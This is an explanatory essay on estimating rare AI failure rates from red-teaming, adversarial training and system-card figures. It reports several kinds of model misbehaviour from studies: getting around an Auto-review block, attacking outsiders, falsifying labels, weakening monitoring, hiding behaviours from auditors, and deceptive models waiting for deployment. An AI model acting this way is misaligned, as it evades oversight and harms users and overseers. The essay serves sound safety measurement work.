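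## What adversarial training and red-teaming do and do not show

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. Developers usually judge the result by how often attacks still succeed. That figure is an average over the attacks that somebody chose to try:

attack success rate = Σ a(c) r(c),

where a(c) is the chance that the red team tries input c, and r(c) is the model's failure rate on it. The deployment failure rate is Σ p(c) r(c). Both sums contain r(c), but nothing connects a(c) to p(c). An attack success rate of 20% is therefore compatible with a deployment rate of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

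A better search raises the success rate even when the model stays the same. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and reports an "elicitation rate", the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) added a stronger search to Bloom, and the average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100% on the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

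Even rates measured on real use hold only for the users sampled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looked for severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission. It found them in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

### From attacks to a rate

A red team could estimate the failure rate in deployment if it knew the probability of trying each attack, knew the probability p of the same inputs in deployment, and had some chance of trying every input that can cause a failure. Human attackers rarely meet even the first requirement. Someone who edits a prompt thirty times until it works cannot say how likely that final wording was, because many other series of edits could have led to it.

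Partial information still gives a lower bound. For any set S of inputs,

μ ≥ p(S) × (average failure rate on S in deployment),

because failures outside S can only add to the total. If S is a single prompt, p(S) is usually too small for the bound to be useful. A broader category works better. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user query that lead a model to break its developer's guidelines. They point out that optimised attack strings are ones that real users are unlikely to type, while their categories are general enough to turn up in deployment.

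Suppose such a category makes up one in 20,000 logged conversations, and the model fails on 4% of the logged queries in it. The failure rate in deployment is then at least two in a million, before allowing for sampling error. The 4% has to come from logged queries, because queries that a language model writes to fit the category may be harder or easier than real ones.

Without a value for p(S), a successful attack shows only that the failure is possible. Anthropic describes the failures in one set of its agent experiments as "early warning signs" rather than real-world incidents, which is a fair description of most red-team findings.

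### Propensity bounds

Transluce has developed a lower bound for the other factor, the failure rate r(c) on a given prompt. It trains language models called investigator agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that when the behaviour is very rare, the agent almost never earns a reward. It therefore can't tell a prompt that triggers the behaviour once in a million replies from a harmless one.

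Transluce addresses this by sampling replies from a separate proposal model and using them to compute the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower limit on how often and how strongly the tested model shows the behaviour. The bound gives the agent a smoother reward, so it can improve a prompt long before the behaviour is common enough to appear in samples from the tested model.

For a yes-or-no failure, a bound of this kind follows from the fact that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. If a share ρ of the proposal's replies are failures, then

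ln r(c) ≥ ln ρ + average of ln[p(y|c)/q(y|c)] over failures y drawn from q.

In the earlier example, the altered copy complied half the time and every harmful reply had a weight of 0.0002. The bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000, which equals the original model's rate.

The right-hand side is lower than ln r(c) by the reverse KL divergence between the proposal's failures and the model's own. A proposal that misses a kind of failure therefore makes the bound too low, and only sampling error can make it too high. In the database example, a proposal that never produces faulty migration scripts gives half the true rate. The gap can be much larger for long replies, because the divergence adds up over tokens. So a low bound is only weak evidence of safety, even though a high one is strong evidence of a problem.

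Transluce tested the method on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, the agents found previously unknown behaviours of concern, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. One Qwen model advised a simulated user with depression to injure themselves. Schwettmann says these techniques do not show how likely such situations are in the real world. To estimate that, Transluce uses data from real users where it is available, and is also building realistic user simulators.

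### What a better attack score is worth

Suppose a model fails in 10 of every million uses, and 6 of those failures are of kinds the red team knows how to trigger. The developer trains on the attacks, and attack success falls from 20% to 1%. If failures of those kinds also become 20 times rarer in deployment, they fall from 6 per million uses to 0.3. If the other 4 stay the same, the total falls from 10 per million to 4.3.

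| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 20% | 1% |
| Failures of attacked kinds, per million uses | 6 | 0.3 |
| Other failures, per million uses | 4 | 4 |
| Deployment failure rate, per million uses | 10 | 4.3 |
| Typical estimate from the old proposal, per million uses | 6 | 0.3 |

Attack success has fallen by 95% and the failure rate in deployment by 57%. Even perfect training on these attacks could lower the failure rate in deployment by only 60%.

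The assumption that real failures fall as fast as attack success may be too generous. If the model has partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, its responses to ordinary requests of the same kind will improve less. Training could also reduce some of the other failures, if the model learns something general from the attacks. A developer can't determine the 60% from the attacks alone, and needs failures found another way, such as in a random sample of traffic.

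The last row of the table assumes that the tester's proposal produces the same kinds of failure as the red team and almost never produces the others. Before training, its typical estimate was 40% too low. Afterwards it is 93% too low, although the model is safer. In general, if the proposal covers a share s of the original failures, and training leaves a fraction k of those, then

true rate / typical estimate = 1 + (1 − s)/(s·k).

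With s = 0.6, this ratio is 1.7 before training (k = 1) and 14 afterwards (k = 0.05). It grows without limit as k approaches zero, so the old proposal becomes more misleading as training works better on the attacked failures.

The input weights p(c)/q(c) are still correct after training because they do not depend on the model. Weights for a proposal over outputs need updating because p(y|c) now refers to the trained model.

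The developer therefore has to search the trained model for failures again and build a new proposal from the results. Repeating the old search is likely to find the same kinds of failure, or none. A different search method or a different team has a better chance of finding the remaining failures.

The new proposal can also have gaps, so the developer needs a separate test on data that influenced neither the training nor any decision about when to stop it, such as held-out traffic. At 4.3 failures per million uses, the developer would need to test about 700,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Using the test to choose between versions of the model would bias the result, just as tuning a proposal on the final sample does.

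Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues take explicit precautions against this kind of circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*, which measures how a model's surroundings affect its tendency towards unsanctioned behaviour. Publishing a test can also make its results unreliable. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* (2026) found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models broke the rules significantly more often on a widely circulated safety prompt, and on rewordings of similar length. The suggested explanation is that the prompt had entered their training data. Contamination can therefore bias a test in either direction.

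### Adversarial training on injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to reach very high reliability, shows how far attack results and natural failure rates can differ. The study used a language model that continued fan fiction by one sentence, and it treated a sentence that introduced a new physical injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored each sentence and blocked those it classified as introducing an injury.

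Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, oversampled injuries by selecting story excerpts in which they were likely and by repeating injurious examples up to five times in training. About 10% of the initial training examples were injurious, compared with 2.4% in a natural sample. The team chose the blocking thresholds after training, by asking people to compare filtered and unfiltered stories, and did not reweight the examples. Choosing the thresholds this way compensates for the uniform shift in scores that oversampling causes. The thresholds blocked anything with a score above about 0.2%, which removed around a quarter of harmless sentences with little loss of story quality.

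They then collected attacks in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to slip injuries past the classifier.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier, removing one ordinary example for each new example it added, so every classifier had 166,210 training examples. Finding an attack with the tool took 13 minutes on average against the first classifier and 26 against the last. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

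There was no visible improvement on natural data. In 100,033 new examples, 2,447 of them injurious, the first and last classifiers each missed two injuries, and one intermediate classifier missed three. A count of two is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.2 to 7, so the test could not have detected a halving or doubling of the failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring such reliable classifiers by random sampling is expensive, and suggest multilevel splitting as one alternative.

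Attacks designed for the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses existed before the training. The worked example shows the same pattern. Attack times also depended on the attacker. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, while researchers using the same tool wrote more blatant injuries that the classifier still missed.

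In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler told Filan that the results were a little disappointing because the team had hoped to make failures far rarer. He also explained why they had measured both resistance to attacks and the natural failure rate. A model that hides bad intentions could wait for a clear sign that it has been deployed, and attacks are meant to catch this by showing it unusual inputs. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but eventually would in deployment. Only the natural failure rate reflects that second strategy. Filan suggested a third, in which the model steers events towards a situation it has never met in training and fails there. Ziegler replied that the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour, which overseers should detect and stop.

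For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. Stronger adversarial training against confessing made the behaviours harder for auditors to uncover. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have recorded an improvement, although the behaviour was still there.

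### Minimising an estimated probability

Wu and Hilton argue that any good estimate of a rare failure's probability could also serve as a training target. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters θ, gradient descent can lower it. With importance sampling over N inputs,

μ̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ w_i r(c_i; θ), so ∇μ̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ w_i ∇r(c_i; θ).

Inputs on which the model never fails contribute nothing to the gradient, so each update trains the model on the failures the search found. This is adversarial training with importance weights. Without the weights, the update would minimise the attack's success rate instead of the model's failure rate in deployment.

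The more general formulation is meant to include methods that estimate the probability of failure without finding a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256 for that string.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 40 zero bits, which happens once in 1.1 trillion inputs. At a billion uses a day, it would misbehave about once every three years. A red team that tried 10 million inputs would have roughly a 1 in 110,000 chance of finding a failure, so adversarial training would almost certainly have no failures to train on. A method that recognised the hash inside the network could calculate the correct failure rate by multiplying 40 factors of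 one half. Training the model to lower that estimate might remove the behaviour.

No existing method can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophic action for a large model. In Wu and Hilton's tests, searching for inputs beat extrapolating from internal activations. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sketches how estimation methods might work. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, if the features are independent, but 1% if they always occur together.

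The center gives a counterexample to its own simplest approach, which models a network one layer at a time. In the example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and then checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats them as independent and equally likely to be yes or no, so it estimates a 50% chance of a match.

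Errors like these are more dangerous in training than in testing. Gradient descent favours any change that lowers the estimate, and making the estimate wrong can be easier than making the model safer. With a stale proposal distribution, the estimate also approaches zero while the failures it misses remain. Adversarial training is still one case of a broader method, but every version of that method needs a check that is independent of the estimate being minimised.

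Latent adversarial training, which Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares with extrapolation, is a more practical approach. The developer searches for small changes to the model's internal activations that cause a failure, rather than for a bad input, and trains the model to behave well despite them. This can work when failing inputs are too hard to find. But as with splitting on internal states, some of the altered states may not correspond to any real input.

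### Ruling out catastrophes instead of averaging

Some failures may be so bad that a developer won't accept any rate above zero. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a framework for this case that doesn't use a deployment distribution. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions. During training, an overseer called an oracle can say whether any transcript is catastrophic, including one that never happened. Once the agent is acting in the real world, a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure.

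With unlimited calls to the oracle, the solution is simple:

1. Before each real episode, run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, let the agent act.

Christiano argues that this process must end if the agent learns competently. The obstacle is step 1, because there are exponentially many possible environments. He therefore suggests replacing the full search with an adversary, a second system that learns to create situations in which the agent fails. The agent may act only after the adversary has lost N games in a row. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. Christiano sees serious problems with this approach and doubts it can work on its own.

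If an adversary loses 1,000 games in a row, its chance of winning a game is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. The same limit applies to the real-world failure rate only if the adversary causes failures at least as often as real-world inputs do. *Online Learning 2*, a formal follow-up, models the red team as a probability distribution and acknowledges that the input distribution may be hard to know.

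Christiano also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the essay objected that if the oracle judges only by what the agent observes, an environment could display a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. The oracle would then have to judge the agent's decisions, or the environment would have to be restricted. Christiano's definition partly answers this objection, because it requires the agent to have made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations.

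The Alignment Research Center objects to the worst-case approach because a red team can't search thoroughly enough to rule out failures, so finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe. The center proposes treating the red team as a random process and estimating the probability that it would find a failure, even if it never has. A model that only pretends to be safe should occasionally mistake a test for the real world, which would give it a higher probability of catastrophe than a safe model. The estimate would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish the two. Jones and colleagues have applied a related idea in practice, using forecasts to help divide computing power among several red-teaming models.

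The center concedes that a probability under the red team's process may differ greatly from the probability in practice. If a deceptive model has information about a coming opportunity that the red team cannot imitate, the estimate will not account for that opportunity. This violates the support condition, and an adversary that cannot create the situation would miss it too.

Deployment rates have a further weakness when users attack a system, because the frequency of an input then changes as users learn what works. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time but appears in only one use in a billion. It adds 0.0005 failures per million uses, which a developer might ignore. If someone publishes the attack and it spreads to one use in 10,000, it adds 50 failures per million uses, although the model has not changed. When an attack is easy to copy, its success rate is a better guide to the danger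 than its current share of traffic.

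## Checking an estimate and reporting it

A weighted sample can give a small standard error while missing most of the failures. A tester therefore needs evidence from outside that sample before trusting the estimate.

### Checks on an estimate

The most direct check compares importance sampling with naive sampling on a failure common enough for both to measure. The tester can get one by loosening the definition of failure or by testing an earlier, less safe version of the model. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, a naive sample of 100,000 outputs contains about 100 failures, which gives the rate to within about 10%. Repeating the comparison at a rate of one in 10,000 shows whether the two estimates disagree more as failures become rarer.

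A naive sample with only a handful of failures is a weak reference for checking an estimate. If it contains five, random variation alone could make a perfect estimate look three times too low or more than twice too high. Reichherzer and colleagues tested a strict version of their method, which gave no estimate when its preliminary scan looked unsuitable. It produced estimates for 43 of 51 failure rates, and 39 of those were within a factor of three of the direct count. The other four had direct counts of only one or two failures, so the error may lie in the counts rather than the estimates. A tester should also report the cases without an estimate, since leaving them out here raises the apparent success rate from 76% (39 of 51) to 91% (39 of 43).

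A method that matches naive sampling on common failures can still be wrong about rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tuned its splitting method on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which naive sampling can measure. It then applied the method to tokens as rare as one in a billion, and some estimates on hexadecimal strings were still far too low.

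A second proposal, built from different information, can expose failures that the first one misses. If the first came from steering the model, the second could come from retraining it or from another team's search. Reanalysing the same outputs is not enough, because any failures missing from them will still be missing. Tuning a proposal on too little data can also make it miss failures. When Reichherzer and colleagues cut the labelled outputs for each candidate proposal from 32 to 16, two of their tuning samples missed an important form of failure. With 32 outputs, 95% of estimates were off by a factor of at most 1.84. With 16, that factor rose to 4.52.

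The tester can also compute how likely the first proposal was to produce the failures found by the second. In the database example, suppose the second proposal produces a faulty migration script, and scripts make up only one in 100,000 of the first proposal's failures. The script's weight under the first proposal is 0.25, compared with 0.0000025 for a delete command. The tester can detect the gap from that one script, even if the first proposal never produced any.

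One way to test the whole procedure is to plant failures at a known frequency. Suppose a colleague secretly changes the assistant so that it mishandles 1% of requests to rename folders, which make up one in 10,000 requests. This raises the true failure rate by one in a million. If the estimate does not rise by about that much, the proposal or the judge has missed the planted failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, includes a similar test of a judge called Auto-review, a second model that can block an agent's risky commands. OpenAI edited records of employees' sessions so that an action became disallowed, for example by removing the user's permission. It made 30 such records in each of six categories and measured how many of the actions Auto-review blocked. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review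 blocked ordinary work. Even if Auto-review blocked all 30 actions in a category, its true miss rate for that category could still be almost 10%. Planted failures also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of.

The tester should then check how much of the estimate comes from the largest weights. In one estimate by Reichherzer and colleagues, a single output supplied 99% of the total, and the next sample did not include that output. Recomputing an estimate without its largest contribution reveals this dependence. In the database example with a χ² of 3, each of the 13 script failures supplies about 4% of the total, which is tolerable. However, evenly spread contributions are weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, because a sample with no script failures can have them too.

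Part of the budget should go to a random sample at natural frequency, because it can catch failures that no proposal was designed to produce. A sample of 100,000 uses without a failure cannot confirm an estimate of one in a million, but it makes a true rate of one in 10,000 very unlikely. Sampling can continue after release. If the model and its use stayed the same, judging 1,000 random uses a day for a year without finding a failure would lower the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 0.8 in 100,000.

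### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Researchers compare estimation methods by scoring them on events whose true rates they know. Squared error is a poor score because the most common events determine the ranking. The penalty for an estimate ten times too high is 100 million times as large when the true rate is one in 100,000 as when it is one in a billion. Dividing each error by the true rate before squaring it fixes this, but Yang and colleagues point out that it penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. The penalty is at most 1 for an underestimate, 81 for an estimate 10 times too high, and 9,801 for one 100 times too high, so a method that always returned zero would score better than one that was always three times too high.

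Log error is the same size for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low, but a single estimate of zero makes the average error infinite. Squared log error also rewards understating an uncertain risk. If a tester thinks a rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, the mean is about 5 in a million, but an estimate of one in a million minimizes the expected squared log error.

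*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which stays finite at zero. For a true rate μ and an estimate μ̂, it is

B(μ, μ̂) = ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to μ̂.

The score for a set of events is the average of μ^(α − 2 − γ) × B(μ, μ̂). The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. When α is 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and a higher α penalises underestimates more. Setting γ above zero gives extra weight to the rarest events, whose reference rates are also the least certain.

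The table compares three estimates of a true rate of one in a million, with ε at one in a billion and γ at zero.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | Orders of magnitude off | SPB, α = 1.5 | SPB, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 59 | 993 |
| 0.1 in a million | 0.81 | 1 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 10 in a million | 81 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The effect of a zero depends heavily on ε. Making ε ten times smaller raises the 993 to about 10,000, although the paper's ranking of methods stayed the same over a 10,000-fold range of ε. α matters more, because the ranking of the two best methods changed between α = 1.5 and α = 2. The paper suggests an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. A tester should choose α before seeing the results.

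On its own, B is a proper scoring rule, so a tester who is unsure of the true rate does best on average by reporting the mean of the possible values. In the example with two possible rates, that is 5 in a million. The factor μ^(α − 2 − γ) weakens this guarantee because it depends on the unknown rate. With α at 1.5 and γ at zero, the best report is again about one in a million. Raising α to 2 makes the factor 1, which restores the guarantee.

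Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error. They repeat the estimate many times, measure each error in orders of magnitude, and report the error that 95% of the runs stay within. This score is more stable than an average of squared errors, which can jump when one run gives an extreme overestimate.

The quantile log error ignores the worst 5% of runs. For the database proposal that almost never writes scripts, a typical run of 1,000 draws gives half the true rate, so the quantile log error is only 0.3, or a factor of two, while the average relative squared error is 125. The quantile log error is best reported with the direction of the typical error, which here would show that nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low.

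### What published figures imply about deployment

Developers usually publish simple counts of failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), in which an automated monitor checked answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts for deception and flagged 0.17%. That is 170 answers, so sampling error puts the flag rate on such prompts between about 0.15% and 0.20%. The rate of deception in real use could be higher or lower. To estimate it, a reader would need to know how common each kind of prompt is in real use and how often the monitor is wrong. For example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would account for about 100 of the 170 flags.

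*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts. The upper limit on the rate is about 0.1%, and a model that misgraded once in 10,000 rollouts would pass the same test 76% of the time. The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. If the rollouts repeated a few scenarios many times, they would provide little information about new ones.

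OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra does after Auto-review has blocked a command, and observed no attempts to get around the block. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of rollouts and exploited a gap in the setup in 0.3%. OpenAI's description of the test does not include the number of rollouts, but Sol must have had at least 286, because one case in fewer rollouts would round to 0.4% or more. If each model had only 286 rollouts, Astra's true rate on this test could be as high as 1%.

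Several categories in the card's workplace tests also have a rate of 0.0% for Astra, including destructive actions and weakening security. Because the rates are rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% could include one failure in more than 2,000 runs. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, and 0.3% with it. Asking for confirmation is unlikely to cause disruption, so the difference is probably chance, and the 0.0% should not be read as zero. The tasks were also deliberately adversarial, so their rates cannot be used as deployment rates without weighting.

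A reader can calculate the limits where the card gives counts. The table includes tests by UK AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, and tests of "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents built on Astra.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dots given misleading notifications | 0 of 151 tasks | below 2% |
| Dots sent batches of malicious emails | 0 of 100 runs | below 3% |
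| Falsifying data labels (Apollo) | 17 of 10,000 runs | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| The same, with the harm explained | 0 of 20,000 runs | below 0.015% |
| Attacking outsiders, internet rules not stated (UK AISI) | 60 of 499 runs | 9% to 15% |
| The same, with internet use more clearly forbidden | 2 of 500 runs | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Serious misaligned actions in simulated coding work | 34 of 54,218 tasks | 0.04% to 0.09% |

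OpenAI gives the first result as 0.00%, but a single failure would have made it 0.66%. In the second test, the 100 runs contained 16,600 malicious emails. It is safer to count runs than emails, because the emails in a run all reached the same agent, which may have been harder to fool after the first few. Counting each email separately would lower the limit to 0.018%.

A second search can find what the first one missed, as the UK AISI tests show. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Astra never attacked the two planted off-limits services. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, where it appeared to have internet access, it attacked outsiders in 12% of runs. A clearer rule reduced that to 0.4%, so the deployment rate depends on how often real instructions contain such a rule. Apollo thought its own low rates provided little evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often remarked that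 it was being tested.

The coding simulation comes closest to measuring a deployment rate because it used records of real tasks. Those tasks came from OpenAI's employees, so OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of external safety. Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Some of that drop could reflect missed cases, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less likely to contain incriminating information. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such flags at about 5.5 in 100,000 tasks.

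Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The warning is correct, but readers also need the sample sizes to judge how much evidence a result of zero failures provides.

### What a report should state

A report should include enough detail for a reader to recalculate the estimate and see what the estimate leaves out. Here is an example for the file assistant.

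| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target distribution | Requests logged in October 2026, except those with attachments |
| Failure event | Deleting a file that the user wanted to keep, counted per request |
| Judge | A program that compares files before and after, with a person checking every alarm |
| Proposal | 5,000 random deletion requests and 5,000 random other requests |
| Weights | 1/5,000 for deletions and about 2 for the rest, from 1,000 deletions in 10 million logged requests |
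| Estimate and 95% interval | 1.0 in a million (0.7 to 1.3), from 50 failures, all on deletion requests |
| Largest contribution | 2% of the estimate |
| Coverage checks | 1.2 in a million from another team's proposal; planted failures raised both estimates by the expected amount |
| Never sampled | Requests with attachments, 4% of traffic |

The interval in this example covers only failures on deletion requests. The other 5,000 requests produced no failures, but by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 600 in a million. Testing three million random requests without finding a failure outside deletion requests would lower that limit to about one in a million. The report could then give an upper limit of about 2.3 in a million for requests without attachments.

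The test provides no information about requests with attachments. If the assistant failed on all of them, the failure rate across all traffic would be just over 4%. The report should therefore limit its claim to requests without attachments until somebody has tested the others.
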